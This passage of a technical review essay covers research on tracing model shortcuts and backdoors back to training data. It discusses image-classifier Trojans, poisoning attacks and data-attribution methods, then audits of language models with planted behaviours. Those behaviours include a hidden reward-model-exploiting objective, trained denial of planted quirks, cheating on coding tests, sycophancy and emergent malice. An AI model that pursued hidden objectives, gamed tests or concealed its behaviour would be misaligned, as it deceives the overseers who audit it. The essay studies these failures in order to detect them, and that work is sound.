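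The method would be far more useful if a classifier trained on some artifacts could recognize others. A simple test would be to use the models that Cardozo and colleagues trained, teaching the classifier with the square and the stripe and then checking whether it detects reliance on noise. No later study appears to have done this with training-example explanations, so the closest evidence comes from research on backdoors.

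In a backdoor attack, also called a Trojan, someone gives a model a hidden response to a trigger, often by adding training images that combine the trigger with a wrong label. In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019), researchers trained a detector on 2,048 clean models and 2,048 models with backdoors. The triggers varied at random in position, pattern and transparency, and most were small squares. The researchers then tested the detector on models with triggers of new shapes, such as a heart or a watermark. Its AUC was 0.967 to 0.999 for models of handwritten digits and 0.894 to 0.976 for models of small photographs. On a task with cats and dogs, its AUC was 0.81 to 0.90 for types of network that were not in its training data.

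These results suggest that a detector can generalize if its training models are varied enough, whereas the classifiers in the shortcut test had only one artifact each. But this detector used the models' outputs on ten artificial inputs, not explanations. The inputs started as random noise, and training adjusted them to bring out the differences between clean and Trojaned models, which avoided the problem of choosing a revealing query. A version trained only on clean models was much less reliable, with results ranging from below chance to nearly perfect depending on the task. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (2020) comes closer to using explanations. Its method computes feature attributions for the classes a model did not predict and looks for a few neurons that encode the trigger, and its tests cover more than 1,000 models with varied triggers.

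Detectors in a large government program had more trouble generalizing. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on TrojAI, a program of the US intelligence research agency IARPA in which teams competed to detect backdoors. The evaluators ran detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on the models from the other two. One team's detectors did well on the models from their own round but poorly on the rest. Another team's generalized better with each round, and the latest did well on two sets of models and reasonably well on the third.

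Reese and colleagues also describe "natural Trojans", which models acquire by learning shortcuts such as using the grass behind cows to recognize them, and say that some of the program's methods can help find them. But an ordinary shortcut may be harder to detect than a backdoor. A model usually has to learn a separate rule for a backdoor's trigger, one that overrides the rest of the image, whereas a hospital tag on an X-ray points to the same label as the bones.

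## Automatic searches that start without a suspect

The classifier that learned to interpret explanations was trained on many models with the same artifact, and tracing errors on clean data requires images on which the shortcut fails. An engineer may have neither those models nor those images. A more ambitious method would find the examples that contain the shortcut using only the training data, without a description of the artifact or an affected query.

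Most automatic searches that start without a suspect come from research on backdoors. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) first argued that no program can do such a search without an assumption about what makes a trigger abnormal. They then built a search program and tested it on planted triggers.

### Why a search needs an assumption

Khaddaj and colleagues begin their argument with an example in which they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet and left the correct label, "cat", unchanged. Networks trained on these pictures were then more likely to predict "cat" when someone added a hat to a picture of something else, so the hat worked as a trigger.

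They then showed that an attacker doesn't need to change the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball". The ball and the hat affect a model in the same way and differ only in how they got into the training set. A program that is given only the data has no record of how they got there, so it can flag the hats only by a property, such as rarity or a strong effect, that a natural feature can also have.

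Existing defenses therefore all rely on assumptions, which are often unstated. Some depend on images with the trigger forming a separate cluster in the network's internal representation. Others depend on the trigger being small, but a trigger such as a hat can be large.

The same problem affects accidental shortcuts, as Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN*. Their example has handwritten digits in two colors. The shape matches the label 75% of the time, and the color matches it 85% of the time. In one version, the label depends on the shape, and the color is a shortcut that matches the label 80% of the time in one data source and 90% in the other. In the second version, the label depends on the color, and the shape is a shortcut that matches the label 80% of the time in one source and 70% in the other. When the two sources are pooled in equal parts, both versions produce exactly the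 same data. For example, both features match the label in 0.75 × 0.85, or about 64%, of the examples. No analysis of the pooled examples can determine which feature is the shortcut.

Lin and colleagues trained networks on both versions. One method, which tries to infer the sources, scored 67.2% on new data when shape was the real feature but 17.8% when color was. A method that was given each image's source scored 66.4% and 84.7%, respectively. For X-rays, a record of which hospital took each image could provide this information.

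Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a related limit for backdoors. They consider a detector that is given the whole training set and the exact distribution of clean data. If the number of possible inputs is unlimited, any such detector does no better than guessing on some combination of clean data and backdoor. For finite data, they calculate that a universal detector is feasible only for the smallest tabular datasets. This is a worst-case result, and they stress that detectors can still work in specific settings. A useful detector has to rely on correct assumptions about its setting.

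### Measuring the strength of a feature

Khaddaj and colleagues assumed that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They measured strength with datamodels, which Ilyas, Park and colleagues introduced in *Datamodels* (2022). A datamodel predicts how a network will respond to one particular input, using only a list of which training examples were included.

To build one, a program trains many networks, each on a random half of the training set, for example. For each network it records the margin on the input $x$, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. It then fits a linear formula:

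$$\text{margin}(x; S') \approx \sum_{z \in S'} w_{x,z}$$

Here $S'$ is the training subset, and the weight $w_{x,z}$ estimates how much including example $z$ changes the margin on $x$. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, and the correlation between predicted and actual margins on new subsets was above 0.99.

Sorting the weights for one input ranks the training points for that query. Khaddaj and colleagues calculated the weights using each training example in turn as the input, so their method uses 50,000 rankings at once and nobody has to pick a revealing query.

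They define a feature as anything an image either has or lacks. Let $g(k)$ be the average margin on images with the feature when exactly $k$ other such images are in the training subset. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more:

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

A picture of a rare dog breed has a large effect on other pictures of that breed, while one more picture with some sky in it changes little. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that, if the datamodels are accurate, the weights give a good estimate of this strength. For a feature that $p$ of the $n$ training images have, with $\Phi$ as the set of those images, the estimate is

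$$s \approx \frac{1}{p^2}\sum_{x\in\Phi}\sum_{z\in\Phi} w_{x,z} \;-\; \frac{1}{p(n-p)}\sum_{x\in\Phi}\sum_{z\notin\Phi} w_{x,z}$$

The first term is the average effect that images in the group have on each other, and the second is the average effect that the remaining images have on the group. If tagged X-rays raise each other's margins by an average of 0.03, and untagged X-rays raise the tagged ones' margins by an average of 0.001, the strength of the tag is 0.029.

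Finding the trigger then means finding the group of images with the highest strength. Checking every group is impossible, so the program starts with a random group and swaps images in and out as long as the total improves. Because the group's size is unknown, the program repeats this 1,000 times for each of ten sizes, from 10 to 5,120 images. Images that appear in many of the final groups get a high score, and the program removes the top 10%.

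### Results on planted triggers

Khaddaj and colleagues tested the search on eight attacks on CIFAR-10, training 100,000 networks for each. The triggers were small black marks or sets of patterns. In four attacks, they changed the label of each altered image to the attacker's class. In the other four, they altered only images already in that class and kept the labels, as experimenters do when they plant a shortcut. In two of these four, they also distorted the images to make the trigger more effective.

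The table gives two AUC values for each attack. The first checks the assumption by calculating strength from the true list of altered images, and the second measures the performance of the search itself, which didn't have that list. The last two columns show accuracy on test images with the trigger, before and after removing the suspicious examples and retraining.

| Attack | Images altered | AUC, true list | AUC, search | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
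|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label changed, first trigger | 1.5% | 0.999 | 0.943 | 19.9% | 85.1% |
| Label changed, first trigger | 5% | 0.993 | 0.923 | 12.9% | 83.1% |
| Label changed, second trigger | 1.5% | 0.980 | 0.744 | 49.6% | 84.1% |
| Label changed, second trigger | 5% | 0.977 | 0.802 | 10.7% | 83.7% |
| Label kept, image distorted | 1.5% | 0.999 | 0.934 | 75.6% | 83.7% |
| Label kept, image distorted | 5% | 0.999 | 0.932 | 41.9% | 84.8% |
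| Label kept | 5% | 0.970 | 0.911 | 71.7% | 84.0% |
| Label kept | 10% | 0.983 | 0.955 | 52.1% | 84.7% |

The last two rows are the most relevant to shortcuts. The trigger had only a moderate effect there, since the networks assigned 26% and 51% of the test images with the trigger to its class. The search still found most of the altered images. A rival defense did slightly better than the search in the first six rows but worse in these two, leaving accuracies of 82.3% and 71.3%. That defense assumes that altered examples don't help a network classify clean ones, which is false for a correctly labeled picture with a mark in the corner and would also be false for tagged X-rays of children.

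The second row required a change in subset size. With half of the training set in each subset, the AUC for the true list was 0.609. Each subset still contained about 1,250 altered images, so the networks had already learned the trigger and one more example added nothing. Removal-based scores have the same weakness when hundreds of X-rays share a tag. Reducing each subset to 30% of the data raised the AUC to 0.993. Khaddaj and colleagues could diagnose the problem because they knew which images they had altered. Someone searching for an unsuspected shortcut would have to try several subset sizes without knowing which one was right.

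The search is also better suited to cleaning a dataset than to explaining what is wrong with it. In the first row, 750 of the 50,000 training images had the trigger, and the program removed 5,000, so at least 85% of the removed images were harmless. The trigger may be more common among the highest-scoring images, but Khaddaj and colleagues didn't test whether a person looking at them would notice it.

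### Accidental shortcuts and strong legitimate features

The search doesn't depend on an attacker. It would treat a hospital tag that got into the data by accident just like one that somebody planted, and the hat argument implies that it couldn't do otherwise. But the reason for trusting the assumption doesn't carry over to accidental shortcuts. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that if some other feature is stronger than the trigger, that feature would make a better trigger, so a defense has no reason to prefer the planted one. This is sensible when the goal is to stop an attacker from controlling the model, but it doesn't help when the strongest feature in the data is a rare dog breed, which the model ought to use.

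In that case, the search would return the breed, and removing those images would damage the model. The search would also return something for a dataset without any shortcut, because some group always has the highest strength. None of the eight experiments tested the search on data without a planted trigger, so they don't measure its false-alarm rate. Pichler and colleagues observe that almost all backdoor defenses omit this test.

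The search also can't distinguish a perfect shortcut from the trait it coincides with, because a feature's strength depends only on which images have it. If every child in the training set has a tag and no adult does, "tag" and "child" describe the same set of images and have the same strength. The search might return the tagged children without showing whether the tag or the bones linked them.

Jain and colleagues applied a similar table of weights to accidental shortcuts. They also note that the problem has no general solution, because for any imperfect classifier one can define a group made up entirely of its mistakes. They assume that the groups people care about rely on different training examples than the rest of their class. In the automatic version of their method, a program takes the validation images of one class, gives each its list of weights, and finds the direction in which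 these lists vary most. It puts the 35% of images at one end into a separate group, then removes the training examples that most harm the worse-off group.

This raised accuracy on the worst group from 57.9% to 81.0% for birds photographed on land or water, and from 45.9% to 83.8% for blond hair, which is mostly a female trait in that dataset. The gains show that researchers can use the weights to find a hidden group without a label for it. For a set of sentence pairs, however, the researchers had a suspect, because they inspected several directions and picked the one that separated examples with and without negation.

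They then tried seven ImageNet classes with no labeled groups. The program split photographs of tench, a fish, by whether a person was present, and photographs of cauliflower by whether it was cooked or raw. A classifier that relies on the person to recognize a tench has learned a shortcut, but the two kinds of cauliflower may just look different. The program does not distinguish between these cases, so someone has to decide which split reveals a fault.

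### Starting from one affected image

Finding a single image that the model gets wrong because of the planted data makes the search much easier. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, assume somebody has found one, for example because a permission system let in a stranger. They then look for the training images that caused the mistake ("poisons") so that the model can be retrained without them.

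They tested three attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The first puts a small patch in the corner of training images and changes their labels. The second also changes labels, but its pattern covers the whole image and is invisible to people. The third, Witches' Brew, makes faint changes to correctly labeled images so that the model misclassifies a chosen test image. Between 125 and 500 of the 50,000 training images were poisoned.

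The standard method in the comparison was EK-FAC, a way of approximating influence functions for deep networks. It flags every training image whose influence on the affected query exceeds a threshold. Δ-Influence uses the same scores but measures how they change when the query is altered. It gives the query a random label and blurs, rotates or recolors it, which should break the link with the poisons and cause no consistent change in the influence of most other training images. It repeats this with several alterations and flags the images whose influence drops sharply nearly every time.

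| Attack | Poisons found, EK-FAC | Flagged images that were poisons, EK-FAC | Poisons found, Δ-Influence | Flagged images that were poisons, Δ-Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible pattern, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 2.9% | 100% | 13.3% |
| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-10 | 17.4% | 0.8% | 19.4% | 3.3% |
| Patch, CIFAR-10 | 67.1% | 2.8% | 99.1% | 17.6% |
| Invisible pattern, CIFAR-100 | 96.8% | 0.9% | 100% | 2.9% |
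| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-100 | 47.2% | 0.4% | 62.4% | 2.1% |
| Patch, CIFAR-100 | 70.0% | 3.2% | 96.9% | 37.3% |

Li and colleagues summarize EK-FAC as detecting only a few poisoned points with low precision. Their detailed results support the claim of few detections mainly for Witches' Brew. In the other four cases, EK-FAC found at least two thirds of the poisons, and false alarms were the bigger problem. To find all 500 images with the invisible pattern in CIFAR-10, it flagged about 17,000 images, a third of the training set, while Δ-Influence flagged fewer than 4,000.

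Retraining without the flagged images brought the attack's success rate below 5% in all six cases with Δ-Influence and in three of the six with EK-FAC. Retraining can stop an attack even when most of the poisons remain in the training data. For Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, removing the 19.4% of poisons that Δ-Influence found stopped the attack completely, while removing only the other 80.6% left it fully effective. A method that finds a small share of the poisons has therefore not always failed, because it may have found the ones the attack depends on.

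The false alarms are more serious for a person trying to understand the fault. Even with Δ-Influence, most of the flagged images in every row are clean. Using more affected queries lowers the share of false alarms. On a set of larger photographs with a planted patch, poisons rose from 49% of flagged images with one query to 67% with five.

The method needs an affected test image. When Li and colleagues used a known poisoned training image as the query instead, Δ-Influence failed to stop Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, although it succeeded on CIFAR-100. The engineer with the knee model can't supply an affected image, because nothing looks wrong when a tagged X-ray gets the correct diagnosis. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) searches for the attacked query itself, using groups of training examples with unusually high influence. It also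 corrects the scores because influence functions tend to overlook examples with low loss. But an attack on one target makes that target unusual, while a hospital tag could affect every X-ray of a class in the same way.

### Starting from patterns in the data

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) describes a program that looks for patterns in the training texts that correlate with a label, then edits texts to test whether the model relies on those patterns. The program doesn't rank training examples for a prediction.

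A language model first reads small batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, such as whether the second sentence contains "not" or "never". The program runs this code on 5,000 examples and keeps the patterns that are statistically linked to a label both in one part of the data and in a second part set aside for checking. For MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs, the program removed duplicates and faulty code from 625 proposals, which left 172, and kept the ten that scored best.

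To check whether a classifier uses a pattern, another language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. If the classifier then gives a clearly lower probability to the label linked to the pattern, the pattern counts as verified. Nine of the ten patterns were verified for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a similar model trained more extensively. For instance, removing the overlap between the two sentences lowered the probability of "entailment" by about 15 percentage points. The pattern with the strongest statistical link to its label failed the check on both models, although it had only 27 edited examples.

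The check can also separate shortcuts from strong legitimate features, which the search for the strongest feature can't do. It didn't flag any of the sentiment words tested from the film reviews as shortcuts, despite their strong links to the label. When "excellent" was removed from a review that still praised the film, the prediction stayed the same, as it should. Here the assumption about what is abnormal comes from the editing model, because preserving the label requires information about what the label means.

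Passing this test doesn't always mean that a pattern is a shortcut. In a collection of online comments labeled as toxic or not, all ten patterns passed. Six included words for groups, such as religions or races, and these are clear shortcuts. Another consisted of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", and it had the largest effect, about 67 percentage points. An insult is a good reason to call a comment toxic, so responding to one isn't necessarily an error.

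Correcting for the verified patterns improved the models. With the most effective correction method, BERT's accuracy on HANS, the dataset built to expose reliance on word overlap, rose from 52.4% to 65.0%. On the online comments, accuracy for the worst-off group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%.

Ravuru and Srivastava planted no shortcuts and judged the search by whether it found the artifacts that other researchers had already reported, so their results don't show how many shortcuts it misses. The search also didn't start entirely without suspects. The instructions to the language model, GPT-4o, mention word overlap and length ratios as examples of what the code might check, and four of the ten patterns for MNLI are of these two kinds. GPT-4o's training data probably also included some of the many papers about MNLI.

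A less familiar dataset gives a better idea of what the search can discover. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the first half of the program on pairs of chatbot answers in which one answer was marked as better. In one subset, answers that named the Hogwarts houses from the Harry Potter books were more likely to be marked as better, a pattern hardly anyone would have thought to test for. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute it to noise in the data for one topic, and they didn't check whether any model relies on it.

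If someone adapted the program to images, it would probably miss the tags in the X-ray test under its default settings. It discards any pattern that occurs in more than 90% of a label's examples, on the assumption that such a pattern defines the label, so it would discard a tag that appears on every child's X-ray. This rule can be turned off, but a later step compares the model's predictions on examples that have the pattern but a different label, and with a perfect shortcut there are none. Pasting the tag onto X-rays of adults would create such examples.

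Even so, these results are a reason to start with the data when the training set is available. A search for patterns linked to a label doesn't depend on the choice of query, and it produces a description that a person can read and test. It is also cheap, at about $10 in language-model fees for one full run on the sentence pairs, whereas the datamodel search required training 100,000 networks per dataset. Training-point rankings may still be needed for shortcuts that nobody can write as a simple rule, such as a style or a topic, which Ravuru and Srivastava say their program can't detect.

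## Planted behaviours in language models

Language models can pick up habits that are hard to state as a simple rule, such as agreeing with users who are wrong. Developers want to know which training examples taught a model such a habit. Researchers can plant a habit themselves to test methods for finding those examples.

Tests of planted behaviours have the same basic design as tests of planted shortcuts, because the experimenters know which training examples are responsible and can check whether a ranking finds them. A planted behaviour is something the model does, so anyone who triggers it can see it in the output. A shortcut can be harder to notice, because it is a feature of the input and a model can rely on it while still answering correctly.

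### A nonsense word with a known cause

In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to respond to the invented word "frobnitz" with the invented word "QZXBT". The test software is called BehaviorTrace. The model was trained for 200 steps on ten examples that linked the two words, then for 1,000 steps with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to each prompt and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. During the first 200 reinforcement learning steps, a program picked half of the responses at random and gave a large bonus to any of these that contained "QZXBT". A ranking should identify the responses that received the bonus.

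To check that these responses caused the behavior, Nautiyal removed them and retrained the model. In three runs, the number of test prompts, out of 20, that produced "QZXBT" fell by seven, three and six. Removing the same number of other responses at random did not change the number of prompts that produced it.

This is a stronger check than most of the image tests had, but it has two weaknesses. Nautiyal ran it in an earlier, closely matched setup where the bonus was available throughout training, and didn't repeat it for the models used to test the rankings. In the first run, the model still produced "QZXBT" on about 65% of the prompts after the removal. The ten warm-up examples were evidently part of the cause too, although the test doesn't count them.

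### Gradient size as a control

Nautiyal first ranked the responses by comparing the gradient of each response's training step with the gradient of producing "QZXBT". The score is the share of bonus responses among the top N, where N is the total number of bonus responses. As a control, Nautiyal also ranked the steps by gradient size alone, without specifying any behavior.

| Ranking | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
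|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| TRAK-style | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.415 |
| TracIn | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| Gradient size only | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Random ranking | 0.087 | 0.100 | 0.081 |
| Random choice from the bonus period | 0.472 | 0.468 | 0.432 |

The first three methods scored more than four times chance, but gradient size did about as well, and in two of the three runs it did better than any of them. Picking responses at random from the first 200 steps, which requires knowing only that the cause lay there, would have beaten every method (last row).

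The reinforcement-learning algorithm explains why size works. It compares each response with the others in its group, which here are four responses to the same prompt, and gives it an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If one response in a group of four gets a bonus of 8 and the others get nothing, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is about 3.46. The advantages are then 1.73 for the first response and −0.58 for each of the others. A bonus of 1 would give the same advantages. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the gradient.

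The size of a step's gradient therefore depends largely on how many of its groups had unequal rewards, and the random bonus made rewards unequal. Ranking steps by gradient size finds the ones where the bonus was active, even though the ranking uses no information about "QZXBT".

These methods also could not distinguish between responses within a step, because they all shared one gradient. When Nautiyal looked only at the bonus period, every method scored within about 0.03 of chance. The high scores in the table show that the rankings identified the steps that had changed the model, but not the responses that had taught it the word.

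A different confound affects LESS, a method that selects training data by gradient similarity. Kim and colleagues found that examples with a single letter as the answer were 3.7 times as common in its published selections for a multiple-choice benchmark as in the full pool. A match in answer format can therefore be mistaken for a match in content, just as a large gradient can be mistaken for evidence about a particular behavior.

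### Results that reversed between runs

Nautiyal then calculated a separate gradient for each response. The logs didn't contain the text of the original responses, so this part of the test used new ones generated by a saved copy of the model. The test measured whether a method ranked responses with "QZXBT" above responses to the same prompt without it. This is a weaker test of attribution, since the model hadn't trained on any of the new responses.

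Fluency was a confound. By this point in training, 82% to 93% of the responses contained "QZXBT", so a response without it was unusual, and the model gave the words in such a response a lower probability. Ranking responses by average word probability alone gave an AUC of 0.724 in the third run, compared with 0.721 for gradient size and 0.669 for the best version of gradient cosine.

After a correction for fluency, the outcome depended on the run. The table gives AUC values with 95% intervals.

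| Run | Gradient direction | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.486 (0.415–0.570) | 0.726 (0.655–0.787) |
| 2 | 0.624 (0.548–0.700) | 0.524 (0.428–0.615) |
| 3 | 0.629 (0.573–0.688) | 0.737 (0.684–0.789) |

Only size separated the two kinds of response in the first run, and only direction did in the second. When Nautiyal generated a new set of responses from the second model, the result for direction fell to 0.526, which is compatible with chance. The intervals describe the uncertainty within a single set of responses, so they don't account for how much the results can change with a new run or a new set of responses.

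*f-INE* (2025) describes one method that tries to allow for the randomness of training, and tests it on a small instruction dataset with planted examples that made a model more negative about Joe Biden or abortion. For Biden, the top fifth of the method's ranking contained more than 60% of the planted instructions, compared with 44% for LESS and an expected 20% for a random ranking. Despite this improvement, a person would still have to read a fifth of the dataset to find most of the planted instructions.

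One signal in BehaviorTrace was positive in all three runs. Nautiyal took the gradient for the word "QZXBT" alone, not the whole response, and compared it with a target built from places where the word occurs in real responses. The cosine was 0.230, 0.114 and 0.295. When the target had "QZXBT" at the start of a reply, where the model doesn't normally put it, the cosine was close to zero in two runs and −0.111 in the third. Sharing the word is therefore not enough to produce a match. Nautiyal doesn't report how well an ordinary word from the same responses would match, so it is unclear how specific the signal is to the planted behavior.

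The result agrees with the earlier finding for named-entity recognition, where scoring individual words located a planted artifact much better than scoring whole examples. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a faster way to get such scores, which needs only one backward pass per training example. The method was designed for tasks such as finding a trigger phrase or a false fact in a long document, and it might not help with a habit that affects a whole response, such as flattery.

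Nautiyal supplied the behavior to look for in every part of the test. Even the best signal requires a target made from the word "QZXBT", and someone who knows that word could search for it. Nautiyal acknowledges that a text search combined with the record of rewards would nearly reproduce the list of responsible responses. The test is therefore useful for exposing faults in attribution methods, but success on it would be little evidence that a method can find a behavior nobody suspects.

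### Attribution compared with a word search

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, directly made the comparison with text search. They removed every sentence they could find with a certain property from a large collection of text, rather than planting any, and trained one model with those sentences and one without. They kept only the queries that the first model got right and the second got wrong, so the removed sentences are the likely cause of the first model's correct answers. The retraining check applies to the same models as the rankings.

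One property was the use of reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself". For queries with this property, at best 30% of the ten training sentences that influence functions ranked highest also had it. Keyword search scored 100%, because it could match the pronoun directly. Influence functions did better on sentences such as "There are few cars", where up to 86% of the top ten had the right property, and keyword search did worse. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that keyword search also beats gradient methods on some earlier benchmarks and loses to them on others.

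These scores come from a favorable setup. Sindlinger and colleagues gave the program both the correct sentence and a wrong version, such as "The boy hurt herself", and ranked training sentences by the difference in their influence on the two. Ranking by the correct sentence alone was inadequate for reflexives and one other property. But to write the wrong version, a user has to know which part of the sentence is in question, and someone who doesn't suspect a problem won't know that.

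Many of the highly ranked sentences without the property were still related to it. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn which pronoun goes with "boy". Counting only exact matches may therefore undercount the relevant sentences in the rankings. But a person reading the top ten would see direct and indirect causes mixed together, with no labels to distinguish them.

### A blind search for a hidden objective

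A test by researchers at Anthropic came closer to the engineer's situation, because the people examining the model didn't know what was wrong with it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. Reward models are programs that score responses during training. The researchers first trained the language model on documents describing errors that reward models make, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. Of the four teams that investigated it, three had access to its parameters and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts.

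The three teams with full access found the hidden objective, and the fourth did not. The successful teams analyzed the training data, but also tested the model's behavior and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. The fourth team lacked both the data and the parameters, so the game doesn't measure how much the data contributed.

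A later experiment with an automated investigator separates the two better. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) had a language model decide whether someone had fine-tuned another model for harmful purposes. They audited eight harmful fine-tuned models and five harmless ones 20 times each, and varied what the investigator could do. None of the harmful datasets contained examples that a content filter would catch individually.

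| What the investigator could do | Harmful models detected, 1% false alarms | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Send prompts to the models | 1.4% | 0.563 |
| Read individual training examples | 23.1% | 0.849 |
| Both | 20.3% | 0.788 |
| Both, with summaries of the whole dataset | 43.7% | 0.833 |
| All tools | 56.2% | 0.811 |

Access to the training data clearly helped the investigator. With prompts alone, it was barely better than chance because it couldn't identify which prompts would bring out the harmful behavior. With the data, it could choose prompts based on the training examples. In some cases it found an unusual phrase in the examples and put it in a prompt, and the model's behavior changed. A training-point ranking usually requires the opposite order, because the user must supply the revealing query before seeing any training examples.

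The summaries also made a large difference. When the investigator could read only one example at a time, it tended to miss harmful examples that made up just 1% of a dataset. It noticed them when a program summarized every part of the data.

The percentages are uncertain because each row includes only 100 audits of harmless models, so a false-alarm rate of 1% is a single audit. The drop from 23.1% to 20.3% may be due to chance. The investigator also had an easier task than the teams in the auditing game, because it only had to give the model a risk score and harmful fine-tuning was a known possibility. Still, the experiment is good evidence that searching the training data can reveal what to test. It used no influence scores or similarity rankings, so it doesn't support training-example explanations in particular.

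### Descriptions compared with demonstrations

Another reason the auditing game is a poor guide to hospital tags is that some of its training documents described the reward models' errors in plain language. A person who found one of these documents could read what the model had learned. An X-ray with a tag contains no such description, so a person has to compare several images to notice that the tag tends to appear with the diagnosis.

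*AuditBench* (2026) provides some indirect evidence on whether this matters. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues planted 14 behaviors in language models, including flattery and a hidden loyalty to one country. For each behavior, they trained some models on 40,000 documents that described it and others on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with ordinary conversations. They also trained the models not to admit to the behavior. An automated investigator that had not seen the training data then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was planted.

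With ordinary prompts and the milder form of training against confession, the investigator identified the behavior in about 40% of audits of models trained on descriptions and about 34% of audits of models trained on demonstrations. The gap became much larger when a second program wrote many fragments of text for the model to continue. This raised the success rate to 86.6% for models trained on descriptions but helped only modestly with the others, probably because a model trained on descriptions tends to reproduce their content when it continues a text. The investigator could then read about the behavior almost as if it had the training documents.

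Descriptions therefore seem easier to find than demonstrations, at least once the investigator can access the text. The comparison is imperfect because the two kinds of model had very different amounts of training data, and nobody has directly compared written descriptions with a visual tag. But a tagged X-ray is much more like a demonstration, so the three teams' success is weaker evidence for the engineer with the knee model than it first appears.

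Sheshadri and colleagues also saw investigators overlook evidence they already had. In one case, the planted behavior was cheating on programming tasks by writing code that fits only the test cases. A sparse autoencoder turned up features related to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. This resembles the gap between trained programs and people in the earlier tests.

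### Causes spread across a whole dataset

All of these tests rest on the assumption that certain examples are responsible for a behavior, but some behaviors may not come from any small set of examples. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied a behavior that nobody had planted. They measured how often the language model OLMo 3 gives up a correct answer when the user objects. The rate rose from 12% to 32% during a stage of training in which the model learns from pairs of responses, one marked as better than the other.

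Blank and colleagues found no example of the behavior in the data. Only 4% of the examples had more than one exchange, and a user corrected a fact in just 11 of the roughly 260,000 pairs. In those cases, the user usually made a reasonable request. The better responses weren't more agreeable in general either. About 5.9% of them agreed with a view the user had expressed, compared with 6.4% of the worse ones.

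The cause was which models had written the responses. In about half of the pairs, a large model had written the better response and a small model the worse one. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in to an objection. A new model trained on these pairs alone picked up the large model's habit, giving in at a rate of 35%, even though the responses had nothing to do with that habit. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that the small model's responses counted as better, the rate fell to 0.6%.

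They then tried to find the responsible pairs with a method from Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*. It works with a model's internal activity, which it averages over a response to get a list of numbers $h$. Each training pair $d$ gets the score

$$s(d) = \cos\big(\bar v,\; h(\text{better}_d) - h(\text{worse}_d)\big)$$

The vector $\bar v$ describes the behavior as the average difference in internal activity that goes with the change in behavior over this training stage. A pair scores highly if the difference between its two responses points in the same direction as $\bar v$. Removing the 60,000 highest-scoring pairs did not reduce the model's tendency to give in.

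This result doesn't show that the ranking was bad. Blank and colleagues also found that 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to produce the full effect, so more than 70% of the data could be removed without changing it. If the cause is spread that evenly, deleting 60,000 pairs couldn't remove it, even with a perfect ranking. Hundreds of tagged X-rays create a similar problem for removal-based scores, but a person looking at those X-rays can see the tag, while someone reading the top-ranked pairs here would see only ordinary questions and answers.

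The same method worked well on a different behavior. Goodfire, an AI research company, examined an earlier model in the OLMo family that had begun to comply with some harmful requests if they included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The cause was visible in the top-ranked pairs, where the response marked as better typically complied with an improper request and the other refused. Removing 30,000 of 378,000 pairs reduced the behavior by 63%. A method that succeeds on one behavior can fail completely on another, and the user may not know in advance whether the cause will be visible in the pairs.

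Both cases suggest checking where the data came from. Twenty models wrote the responses in Goodfire's dataset, and removing the data from the four worst models reduced the behavior by 84%, more than removing the top-ranked pairs did. For the tendency to give in, a record of which model wrote each response would reveal a pattern that nobody could see in the text, much as a record of which hospital took each X-ray can.

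Human preference data may contain more localized causes. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets and found that the preferred responses were slightly more validating on average. The preference for agreement varied with the topic and with whether the user was right, and it was often largest where agreement was appropriate. A search for agreeable responses in such data would therefore return many good ones.

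Training examples can also look responsible for a behaviour without causing it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied models that become broadly malicious after training on narrow bad advice. They identified internal features that drive this change and searched a million web documents for text that activates them. The search returned stories about villains and domination. Training on those documents did not reliably make a model malicious, but training on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. Something about the form or wording of the generated answers therefore mattered more than the subject. Without the extra training run, a reader would probably have taken the retrieved stories to be the cause.

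### When nobody has named the behavior

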